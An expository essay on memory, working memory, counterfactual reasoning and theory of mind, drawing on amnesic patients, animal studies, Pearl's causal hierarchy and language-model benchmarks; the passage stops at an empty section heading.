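The best-known person with developmental amnesia is Jon. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* gives his IQ as 114 and reports that his hippocampi are about half the normal size. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe one of his visits to their laboratory. The lift at the underground station was out of order, so he climbed 171 steps to the street. When he arrived, he said he had come up in the lift, and when asked how he knew, he answered, "I always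 take the lift!" He knew how he usually made the journey but did not remember the one he had just made.

A group of 18 people with developmental amnesia had an average IQ of 95 and an average score of 61 on a general memory scale, where 100 is the population average. They scored high on tests of vocabulary and of associations between concepts.

Semantic dementia is close to the reverse. The front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and people gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects. A patient may no longer know what a zebra is but can often describe what they did yesterday. Their memory for recent events is not perfect, because the disease usually reaches the hippocampus too. It is also difficult to test someone's memory for things they no longer understand.

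In 2000, Kim Graham and colleagues showed people with semantic dementia pictures of objects and later asked which ones they had seen. If the picture was the same, the patients recognised it even when they no longer knew what the object was. If the researchers substituted a different picture of the same kind of object, such as another telephone, the patients did worse with objects they no longer knew. The results suggest that the appearance of a thing can sometimes be enough to remember an encounter with it, whereas Tulving had suggested that episodic memory depends on semantic memory, but not the reverse.

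Evidence from adults with amnesia supports the split much less. Duff and colleagues describe an attempt to teach H.M. the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people learned them in about seven trials, but H.M. had learned none after 20. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe P.S., who lost her episodic memory at 40. She kept her old vocabulary but knew fewer of the words that had entered the language since. Some patients do learn new facts, but slowly. Duff and colleagues conclude that both kinds of memory need the hippocampus.

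Age may explain the difference. A young brain can reorganise itself, so Jon may have learned facts with mechanisms that most people don't use for them. Developmental amnesia would then show that semantic memory can develop without normal episodic memory, but not that the two are separate in everyone else. The tests also differ, because a vocabulary test covers words that people have met hundreds of times, while a test of episodic memory usually concerns something that happened once. After seeing old newsreels once, Jon recalled much less than two people of similar age and IQ. Part of the apparent split between memory for facts and memory for events could therefore be a difference between learning from repetition and learning from a single experience.

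### Is working memory one ability?

K.F.'s case also raised the question of what working memory is. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) argued that if the short-term store were the workspace for thinking, K.F. would have had trouble with learning and comprehension too, but he did not. His score on a standard test of fluid reasoning was just below the average for his age. Baddeley and Hitch proposed a workspace that directs attention, with a separate store for words. Baddeley later developed this into a "central executive" with one store for speech and another for images and locations.

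In some experiments, people had to remember a string of letters or digits while reasoning. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, remembering three items affected neither task. Repeating six random digits slowed people's reasoning, which suggests that a heavy memory load uses something that reasoning also needs.

Researchers still disagree about what working memory is. According to *Evidence for separate backward recall and n-back working memory factors*, some say it is storage space, others say it is the control of attention, and a third group thinks it is the ability to bind items together temporarily, such as a number to its place in a sequence. The study also found that two standard kinds of working memory test, repeating a list backwards and the n-back task, measure different things. In the n-back task, people have to spot when an item matches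 the one that came, say, two places earlier.

Working memory is closely related to fluid reasoning. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews three estimates. In a meta-analysis of 86 samples, the correlation between working memory and intelligence was 0.48. In another, of 14 datasets in which researchers estimated each ability from what several tests had in common, the correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.72. A reanalysis that corrected some problems of method produced an estimate of 0.85. At these correlations, the two abilities share about 23%, 52% and 72% of their variation, respectively.

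Even with a correlation of 0.85, about 18% of people will be above average in one ability and below average in the other, if both abilities follow a normal distribution. At 0.72, the figure is 24%. Some of the correlation may also come from the tests. One influential study used arithmetic problems to measure both reasoning and working memory, so people who were good at arithmetic had an advantage on both. A perfect correlation would still show only that people rank in the same order on both abilities. Motivation or processing speed could produce that order without the abilities being identical.

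Experiments give some evidence about causes. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 students complete patterns of shapes while doing a second task. Students solved fewer patterns when the second task was making up random numbers, which loads the central executive, but not when it loaded only the stores for speech or images. The choice of second task accounted for 15% of the variation in reasoning scores, compared with about 40% of the variation in working memory scores in a separate experiment. They conclude that reasoning must involve much more than working memory. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can look at a pattern again after being distracted but can't hear a digit again. The same interruption could therefore do less harm to reasoning even if both tasks relied on the same ability.

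Training studies give a clearer result. Hagemann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which practice greatly improved performance on the trained tasks and slightly improved performance on other working memory tasks, but had almost no effect on reasoning. The theory that working memory limits reasoning can't be tested by checking whether the puzzles that require people to remember most correlate best with working memory. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, used simulations to show that the theory is compatible with almost any pattern of these correlations.

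Working memory is best treated as a combination of storage and control, much as reading comprehension combines decoding and language. K.F. could reason even though he could hold very few heard words in memory, so control probably explains why working memory is so closely related to reasoning.

### Memory and learning

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, lists learning and memory as separate abilities. It defines learning as acquiring knowledge or skills, and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. These definitions are clear enough, but tests of the two abilities overlap, because a person must learn a list before they can remember it, and must remember it until the test to show that they learned it.

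Brain damage can largely separate the ability to learn new things from the ability to retain old memories. H.M. recognised the faces of people who had become famous before his operation at least as well as healthy people did, but did badly with people who became famous later. He had mainly lost the ability to learn new facts and events, though his old memories may not have been entirely intact either. At 76, he could not describe a single childhood event in detail. Some people with epilepsy have the reverse problem. They learn a list normally and recall it half an hour later, but forget it over the following weeks.

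### What scrub jays remember

Scrub jays hide food and retrieve it later, which lets researchers study memory of events in animals that can't describe them. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson had jays hide peanuts in one part of a sand-filled tray and wax worms in another, with 120 hours between the two. Four hours after hiding the second food, the birds could search the tray. Jays prefer worms, but some had learned that worms rot within 124 hours. These birds searched for the worms if they had hidden them four hours earlier, and for the peanuts if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier. Birds that had never encountered rotten worms searched for the worms in both cases. Before the tests, the researchers removed all the food and changed the sand, so the birds could not have been following a smell.

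The jays therefore knew what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. They may not have remembered the time in the way people do. A bird could follow a simpler rule, such as ignoring worms if its memory of hiding them has faded. But such a fixed rule does not easily explain a later experiment, in which jays learned only after hiding a food that it spoiled quickly, and still changed where they searched.

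Tulving came to think that episodic memory also involves re-experiencing the event. A person can know where and when they were born, for example, without remembering it. A jay's behaviour doesn't show whether it relives hiding the worm, so Clayton and Dickinson called what they had found "episodic-like" memory. On some theories, re-experiencing an event uses the same ability as imagining a future one, though studies of people with amnesia have had conflicting results on this.

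The experiment shows that the jays' memories have the content of episodic memory, but it does not show whether any experience goes with it. The jays remembered a particular occasion after it had happened once, which Jon finds difficult. If episodic memory is the ability to use information about single past events, there is a good case that the jays have some of it.

### Memory in AI systems

A language model can keep information in several places. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain what it learned from its training data, and developers can change them after release by training the model further. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, including the current conversation. Many systems also have an external store, such as a set of notes or documents that the model can search.

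| Part of the system | Closest human equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Semantic and procedural memory | Ordinary use does not change them |
| Context window | Working memory | It can hold a whole book word for word, and it also contains the events of the conversation |
| External store | Episodic memory, or a diary | The model has to find the right note and read it as text |
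| Further training | Lasting learning | Developers usually do it in large batches, not after each experience |

A language model with fixed weights and no external store retains nothing from a conversation once it ends, so people sometimes compare it to the amnesic patient H.M. However, H.M. improved at mirror drawing with practice, while such a model starts every conversation with the same skills. Within a conversation, the model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its context window and use far more new information than H.M. could hold in mind.

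External stores make it harder to decide what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A system that saves a dated record of every conversation can report what happened, where and when, so it would meet the standard that made the jays remarkable. The system does have that ability, but the model may have contributed little more than a search.

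Models may not use information well even when all of it is in the context window. In 2025, Alexis Huet and colleagues tested models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on invented books about events with specific dates, places and people. The models struggled with questions that involved several related events or complicated relations of time and place, even when the books were fairly short. The results show that a model can have a record of events without being able to recall them when needed, but they are not evidence about the best current models, because developers have since replaced the ones tested.

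Continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge or skills after deployment without losing old ones, is a harder problem. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tested one approach by training a small model on short passages and then asking it questions without showing it the text. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages themselves. It answered 47% correctly when it first learned to write its own study material, such as a list of what each passage implied, and then trained on that. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests of learning are still scarce, so it is hard to tell how far newer systems have solved this problem.

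Neural networks have had the same trouble since the 1980s, because new training changes the numbers that store old knowledge. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues suggested that the brain avoids this by using two systems. The hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, then replays them so that the cortex can learn from them gradually, mixed in with older material. An AI system could do something similar by saving its experiences in an external store and training on them later. Jon's case suggests that the fast system may not always be essential, since he learned a great deal about the world despite badly damaged hippocampi.

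## Counterfactual thought and imagining other times

Counterfactual thought, or working out what would have happened if something had been different, resembles several other abilities. Remembering an event, for example, also involves thinking about a situation other than the present one.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The bus will be late. |
| Hypothetical reasoning | If I take the train tomorrow, I will arrive by nine. |
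| Planning | I need to arrive by nine, so I will take the train. |
| Pretence | This chair is a train, and I am the driver. |
| Counterfactual thought | I took the bus and was late. Had I taken the train, I would have been on time. |

Hypothetical reasoning starts from a supposition that may turn out to be true, and planning adds a choice of action. Pretence departs from reality, but a child pretending to drive a chair doesn't have to work out what would really follow.

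Counterfactual thought has to take account of what actually happened. Suppose the bus passenger learns that a storm blocked both the road and the railway that morning. The train would have been late too, because the storm would still have happened. The passenger can leave the storm out when thinking about tomorrow, and taking the train then is still a good idea.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this difference precise by sorting causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels using structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a rule for calculating each of the other variables from the background variables and from one another.

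An association, P(*y* | *x*), is the probability of *y* among the cases where we see *x*. An intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)), is the probability of *y* when we replace the rule for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leave the other rules alone. A counterfactual, P(*y<sub>x</sub>* | *x*′, *y*′), is the probability that *Y* would have been *y* had *X* been *x*, given that *X* was actually *x*′ and *Y* was *y*′. To calculate it, we infer the probable background conditions from what happened, then set *X* to *x* and apply the other rules again.

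The same drug can look quite different at each of the three levels. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of people have natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves everyone with resistance and kills everyone without it. Among people who don't take it, 70% of those with resistance and 30% of those without it survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which only resistant people develop.

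| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many patients survived? | 74% of the treated, 32% of the untreated |
| Intervention | How many will survive if everyone takes the drug, or if nobody does? | 25% if everyone does, 40% if nobody does |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

The drug looks good at the first level because the people who took it were mostly resistant. It looks bad at the second because most people are not resistant. At the third, the doctors were right to withhold it from the patients who died, nearly all of whom lacked resistance. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

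### Two coins

The drug example does not show that counterfactuals go beyond what experiments can reveal. Showing that requires two models that give the same answers at the first two levels but different answers at the third.

Let *X* and *U* be independent fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In model A, *Y* equals *U*. In model B, *Y* is 1 when exactly one of *X* and *U* is 1, a rule called "exclusive or" and written *X* xor *U*. The four combinations of *X* and *U* are equally likely.

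| *X* | *U* | *Y* in A | *Y* in A had *X* been different | *Y* in B | *Y* in B had *X* been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who only watches will see each combination of *X* and *Y* a quarter of the time in both models. Someone who sets *X* will get *Y* = 1 half the time, whichever value they choose and whichever model is true. But suppose we see that *X* and *Y* are both 1 and ask whether *Y* would still have been 1 had *X* been 0. The answer is yes in model A, where *U* must be 1, and no in model B, where *U* must be 0.

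Bareinboim and colleagues interpret a nearly identical pair of models as a medical trial. Let *X* = 1 mean that a patient took a treatment and *Y* = 1 that the patient survived. In model A, the treatment does nothing. In model B, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. A randomised trial would find 50% survival with or without the treatment in both models, however many patients took part. The family of a patient who took the treatment and died couldn't learn from the trial whether the treatment was to blame.

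Experiments can still narrow down the answer. If 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 30% recover without it, at least 60% must recover only if treated, because nothing else could produce the gap. The figure can't be more than 70%, because the other 30% recover without treatment. In the coin example, the same reasoning gives limits of 0 and 50%. Model A is at the lower limit and model B is at the upper one.

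### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. A level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that matches the true model on all the lower-level facts also matches it on the higher-level facts. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the models in which any level collapses have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Exceptions do exist. For example, if *X* is a coin flip and *Y* copies it, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question about them.

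Answering questions at one level therefore generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. More data or computing power at a lower level can't supply this knowledge, but assumptions can. For example, scientists often estimate the effect of an intervention from observations by assuming they know which variables affect which.

The theorem is about which facts determine which other facts, so it has no direct consequences for how minds work. We can use a single causal model to answer questions at all three levels, and a single mechanism in the brain could do the same. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from answering counterfactual questions without the necessary evidence, which they often do by assuming they know how something works. It does support a separation by the logical test in one direction, because we can specify prediction and intervention without mentioning counterfactuals,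 but a counterfactual combines an observation with an imagined intervention.

### Imagining scenes with amnesia

Memory of past events is an obvious source of material for imagining alternatives. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* uses the term "mental time travel" for both reconstructing one's past experiences and picturing oneself in possible future ones. If these are a single ability, people who lose their episodic memory should also have trouble imagining the future.

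Some early cases fitted this prediction. *Eliminating episodic memory?* recounts that in 1985 Endel Tulving described K.C., who after a head injury couldn't recall any event from his life or imagine future ones. When someone asked the amnesic patient H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. But K.C. had widespread brain damage, so his case couldn't show which part of the brain was responsible.

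In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested five patients with damage to both hippocampi and ten healthy people. Each imagined ten scenes, seven in ordinary settings such as a beach or a museum and three from their own possible future, such as a Christmas event. The instructions were to make up something new rather than describe a memory. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1.

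The patients did not find the task any harder, and they felt just as present in what they imagined. Their main problem was that they described separate images instead of a single, spatially coherent scene. One patient tried again with relevant pictures, sounds and smells as prompts, but his scenes were no richer, so he probably did not just lack ideas about what to include. The patients had a reminder of the task throughout and did not repeat themselves, which suggests that they were not simply forgetting the scene as they described it.

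In *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010) reported the opposite. Five patients with hippocampal damage could imagine plausible near-future events normally, and so could a sixth with much more extensive damage. All six could also recall events from the distant past, so they had more memories to build on than someone like K.C.

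Differences in the task may also matter. Race (2012) notes that amnesic patients have mostly done well when they could choose what to imagine, or when their brain damage happened very early in life. These patients may build a scene from general knowledge of how events usually go, just as someone can describe a typical birthday party without remembering one.

P01, one of the five patients in the study by Hassabis and colleagues, imagined scenes as well as healthy people did. So did Jon, whose amnesia dates from early in life. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* notes that both men still recognise some things they have seen before, and that what remains of their hippocampi is active during brain scans. *The effect of hippocampal damage in children on recalling the past* found the same pattern in children with hippocampal damage, who recalled real events poorly but imagined fictitious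 ones normally. A day later they could describe the imagined scenes in as much detail as other children, but they may have been making the scenes up again, because further measures showed that they did not remember them normally.

*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* compares two explanations of why memory and imagination often fail together. One is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past events. The other is that both abilities depend on "scene construction", the process of putting together a coherent scene. The first explanation has trouble accounting for the children, who imagined well despite having few memories of events to recombine. The second can account for them if their remaining hippocampal tissue could still build scenes. Whichever explanation is right, someone can imagine events well despite very poor episodic memory, at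 least if the damage happened early.

### Changing a story without remembering one

Counterfactual thought requires changing something that happened and working out the consequences, which imagining a beach does not. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, tested this ability in six people with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people. The participants read a story about a man and his pilot friend who were in a plane crash, then invented two versions of the day in which one event had been different. All the patients and healthy people produced coherent alternatives.

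The participants also saw a list of 12 changes to the story, ten of which could have altered the outcome. The patients correctly picked out an average of 9.0 of those ten, and the healthy people 9.5. A second test included questions such as who would be more upset, a woman mugged ten feet from her home or one mugged a mile away. The two groups gave the usual answer equally often. The second test is weaker evidence because it had only four questions and a person could answer them from knowledge of how people tend to feel.

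The patients did differ from healthy people in which alternatives they chose. When asked which changes Noel would have thought about afterwards, they picked an average of 3.0 that were easy to consider without picturing a place, but only 1.5 that people tend to visualise. Healthy people picked 3.0 and 2.7. This fits the idea that hippocampal damage impairs the ability to construct scenes, but most reasoning about alternatives evidently doesn't require that ability.

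Mullally and Maguire could not test counterfactual thoughts about the patients' own lives, because the patients did not remember any events well enough to imagine them differently. A researcher could describe a past event to a patient, but the patient would then be reasoning about a story, much like Noel's. Personal counterfactuals may therefore need episodic memory to supply the original event, even if changing the event and following the consequences do not.

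According to *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, spontaneously think less about how things could have gone better, but may still be able to use counterfactuals to infer causes. Patients with damage just above the eyes also did not adjust their gambling to avoid future regret. Thinking of an alternative and reasoning about it may therefore be partly separate abilities. However, the contrast with amnesic patients is limited, because *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that prefrontal patients' trouble with alternatives may reflect trouble with autobiographical memory.

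### The forked tube

Young children and animals can't easily answer questions about what would have happened, so researchers have tested a simpler ability that counterfactual thought seems to require: keeping more than one possibility in mind. In 2016, the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Anyone who realises that the reward could come out of either bottom end should put a hand under each.

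Seed and Dickerson report in *Future thinking* that two-year-olds did not consistently cover both ends, but most older children did. Apes performed like the two-year-olds. Some covered both ends after a few attempts, then went back to covering one. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* found in 2025 that elephants tested alone also performed much like two-year-olds.

Failure to cover both exits is hard to interpret. Seed and Dickerson note that young children and chimpanzees often misjudge where food will emerge even from a bent tube with only one exit. Apes may also find it awkward to cover two exits with two hands. *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) reports that chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24% of trials when researchers dropped two rewards at once through two separate tubes. However, they did so on 3%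 of trials when a single reward could come through either tube, so the awkward movement is probably not the whole explanation.

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) tried a task they thought would suit chimpanzees better. Fifteen chimpanzees each had two pieces of food on separate platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone down a tube to tip one platform and steal its food, but the chimpanzee could prevent this by holding the platform steady. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials when the tube forked towards both, and on 49% when a straight tube led to only one. When they held only one platform under the straight tube, they kept both pieces of food 86% of the time, so they usually knew where the stone would land.

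Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, are not convinced that chimpanzees who held both platforms understood that the stone would hit one or the other. The chimpanzees often held both platforms when only one was in danger. They might also simply want both rewards, and pay more attention to both when there is a tube exit above each. The original task avoids this problem because it has only one reward.

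The first objection is fairly weak. Holding a second platform takes a chimpanzee almost no effort, so doing it unnecessarily isn't a sign of poor reasoning. The second is stronger because it explains the difference between the two kinds of tube. Engelmann and colleagues found no sign that the chimpanzees learned to hold both platforms during the test, but an attention effect would not require learning.

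### Minimal and modal possibilities

In 2020, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed that a mind can represent possibilities in two ways. With a minimal representation, a child imagines the reward coming out on the left, treats that as what will happen, and covers the left exit. With a modal representation, the child marks the same outcome as merely possible and so stays prepared for the other. On this view, two-year-olds can imagine the future but don't yet understand that what they imagine is only one possibility.

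Redshaw and Suddendorf allow that an animal might represent "maybe left" and "maybe right" without representing that exactly one of them will happen. That would be enough to cover both exits of the forked tube, so doing so doesn't prove that a child understands that only one outcome will occur. They date this understanding to between three and five years of age, about when children also begin to recognise false beliefs, which likewise involve a version of the world that differs from reality.

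The evidence is mixed on how well three-year-olds represent possibilities. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds reliably preferred an option that had to produce a reward to one that only might. A child who treated a guess as a fact would see no difference between the two. But in 2022, Leahy, Carey and others reported evidence that representations of possibility are still minimal at age three.

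The ability to answer questions about possibilities can also be separate from the ability to prepare for them. Sarah Beck and colleagues showed children aged three to five a toy mouse that could go down either branch of a slide. Only a minority put a mat under both branches, according to Seed and Dickerson, but the children could say where the mouse would be if it had gone the other way. This may be because preparing requires thinking about possible actions as well as possible outcomes (TuranKucuk and Kibbe, 2024).

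The question about the mouse is also easier than Pearl's counterfactuals. A child who imagines the mouse going down the other branch will get the right answer without using anything that happened on the first run. In the coin example, we had to infer *U* from the actual values of *X* and *Y* before we could answer. Success with the mouse therefore shows that a child can imagine an alternative, but not that they can use evidence from the real event to work out what would have happened in the alternative.

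### Counterfactual tests of language models

AI researchers use "counterfactual" for two kinds of task. In "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models familiar problems with changed rules, such as addition in base nine, where 25 + 36 is 62 because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse than they did under the usual rules, which suggests that they relied partly on procedures specific to the usual version. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

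Adding in base nine requires following an unfamiliar rule and resisting a habit but, unlike Pearl's counterfactuals, does not require inferring anything from an event. A model could therefore do well on tasks with changed rules and badly on Pearl's counterfactuals, or the reverse.

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 problems, was an early test of models on Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even the leading models made systematic errors on its intervention and counterfactual questions. Each problem included all the necessary causal relations and numbers, so the models only had to calculate. They did not have to judge whether the evidence justified a causal conclusion, which is often the hard part in practice.

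*The Illusion of What If* (2026) is about a breakdown of counterfactual reasoning in language models, and *Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation based on their training data, which mostly contain questions about the world as it is, together with their answers. A model can learn those answers, but it doesn't see what the answer would have been under a different premise, just as a doctor never sees how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

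This explanation plausibly accounts for models' errors, but it does not set a firm limit on what they can learn. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out getting counterfactuals from associations alone. Text also contains the results of experiments, descriptions of how things work and arguments about what would have happened, so the theorem does not rule out learning about counterfactuals from text.

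Newer benchmarks make the levels easier to compare. *METER* (2026) asks one question at each level about each of its 4,145 passages, so a difference in scores can't come from one level having harder passages. But a model may be able to answer some counterfactual questions by simply reversing each step the passage describes. If the passage explains that a procedure cleared a blocked artery and restored blood flow, the model can conclude that blood would not have flowed without the procedure.

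That shortcut fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If a fire destroys a house an hour before a flood would have swept it away, the house would have been lost that day even without the fire. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark where models decide whether causal claims are valid. To judge a case like the house fire correctly, a model has to keep the flood when it imagines the day without the fire, as the bus passenger had to keep the storm.

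## Theory of mind

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and asked whether chimpanzees have it. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to make predictions. Like wondering what would have happened without a storm, theory of mind often involves thinking about a situation that isn't real, but in this case another person believes it is.

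Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, videos of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood what the man wanted and that she assumed he knew how to get it. But they accepted that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions, or choosing what she would have done in his place. Putting herself in his place would still require her to recognise his goal, but not to consider what he knew or believed.

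### The false-belief task

If someone's beliefs are true, an observer can usually predict their behaviour from their goals and the facts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others therefore suggested testing whether an animal could predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a test for children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version, which uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is.

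| What happens | Prediction from the facts | Prediction from Sally's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sally watches Anne move the marble | Box | Box |
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away | Box | Basket |

Only the second situation distinguishes tracking the belief from tracking the facts. Children usually start to pass the test at about four. Researchers also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that a child who fails has followed the story.

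A child can pass a false-belief test without attributing a belief to anyone. A child who guesses will be right half the time, and one who expects ignorant people to make mistakes will choose the basket because it is the only wrong container. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" also gives the right answer. A single test can therefore show that a child is tracking more than where the object really is, but not that they have a concept of belief.

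### Autism and Leslie's module

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne test to 20 autistic children with an average age of about 12, 14 children with Down's syndrome who were about 11, and 27 other children who were about four and a half. Only four of the autistic children passed, compared with 12 of those with Down's syndrome and 23 of the youngest group. All the children correctly answered the questions about the marble's real and original locations. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to the real location, so they were probably not guessing. The autistic children did worse than those with Down's syndrome despite having higher mental ages on average, which suggests that their difficulty was not due to low general intelligence.

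Leslie proposed that a dedicated module, the theory of mind mechanism, produces this ability. The module represents a person, an attitude and a content, such as Sally, *believes* and "the marble is in the basket". Because it keeps the content separate from the child's own beliefs, the child can attribute the belief without adopting it. Leslie thought the same mechanism lets two-year-olds understand pretence, for example when a parent pretends a banana is a telephone. He also proposed that the mechanism is impaired in autism.

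Most three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne test, although the theory-of-mind mechanism should already be working by then. Leslie proposes that the mechanism attributes one's own beliefs to other people by default, and that young children find it hard to override this default. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie found the same bias in the eye movements of preschoolers and adults during nonverbal tests. They consider the bias a rational starting point, presumably because most everyday beliefs are true.

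Later evidence made it seem less likely that the autism findings reflected the loss of a single module. In 1995, Francesca Happé found that autistic children typically needed a verbal mental age of about nine to have an even chance of passing, compared with about four for other children. Many autistic people therefore pass eventually, perhaps by using language to work out the answer. Almost any knowledge could also help to predict where Sally will look, such as whether she knows that Anne often moves things. A mechanism for making such predictions could therefore be specialised but not encapsulated.

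### The brain network for thinking about thoughts

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher looked for such a mechanism with brain scans. In 2003, they reported that areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. In a photograph story, someone might photograph an apple on a tree before the wind blows the apple down. The photograph still shows the apple on the tree, just as someone who didn't see it fall may still believe it is there. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated representation apart from the facts, but only the false-belief stories are about what someone thinks.

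These areas also responded little to descriptions of people's appearance. Saxe and Lindsey Powell later found that the areas responded to a character's thoughts but not to bodily sensations such as hunger. The wider theory-of-mind network includes areas in the middle of the frontal and parietal lobes. The frontal area responded about equally to appearance, sensations and thoughts, so it may deal with information about people more generally.

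The network is largely distinct from the language and multiple-demand networks. Researchers still dispute how specialised it is, because the right-hand area also seems to respond when people shift their attention to something unexpected. Some think that two neighbouring patches produce the two responses. There is some causal evidence that the right-hand area helps people reason about beliefs. When Liane Young and colleagues disrupted its activity with magnetic pulses in 2010, people judged failed attempts to harm someone as more acceptable, as if they gave less weight to what the person making the attempt had believed and intended.

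*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports a study that scanned this network in 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults while they watched a short film twice. The study found no broad difference between the groups, though a large one would be expected if autism involved the absence of the network. The network's response to one scene involving complicated false beliefs fell less on the second viewing in autistic adults, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be repeated.

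### Do theory-of-mind tests measure the same thing?

Tests of the same ability should usually correlate with each other, and more strongly than with tests of other abilities. In 2019, Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave children and adults several kinds of theory-of-mind tasks and found little correlation among the scores at any age.

Some tests do correlate, but it isn't clear why. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* used two popular ones. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. In the Strange Stories test, they explain why characters act as they do, for instance by telling a white lie. The two correlated at 0.42 in a group of 89 children and adults. But the eyes test also correlated at 0.35 with stories about physical events, which don't require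 theory of mind. That difference is too small to mean much in a group of this size. Mixing children with adults may have raised both correlations, since the adults did much better on the eyes test.

*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* defends the view that theory of mind is a single ability, arguing that mental-state concepts explain behaviour only in combination. Sally looks in the basket because she *wants* the marble and *believes* it is there. She believes this because of what she *saw*, and she will *feel* surprised when she doesn't find it. Someone who could attribute only one of these states would understand very little of the story.

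This argument shows that the concepts belong together, but not that people who are good at using one will be good at using another. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* does predict that scores on the tests will correlate, so weak correlations are some evidence against its view. They would be stronger evidence if the tests were reliable. Many false-belief tests have only one or two questions, and nearly all adults pass them, so there is little variation in scores to correlate. The eyes test also requires a good vocabulary and attention to faces, while a story test requires reading. The weak correlations are therefore good evidence against using any single test as a measure of theory of mind, but weaker evidence that the ability itself has separate parts. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, note that researchers still disagree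 about whether theory of mind is a single entity.

### Looking without answering

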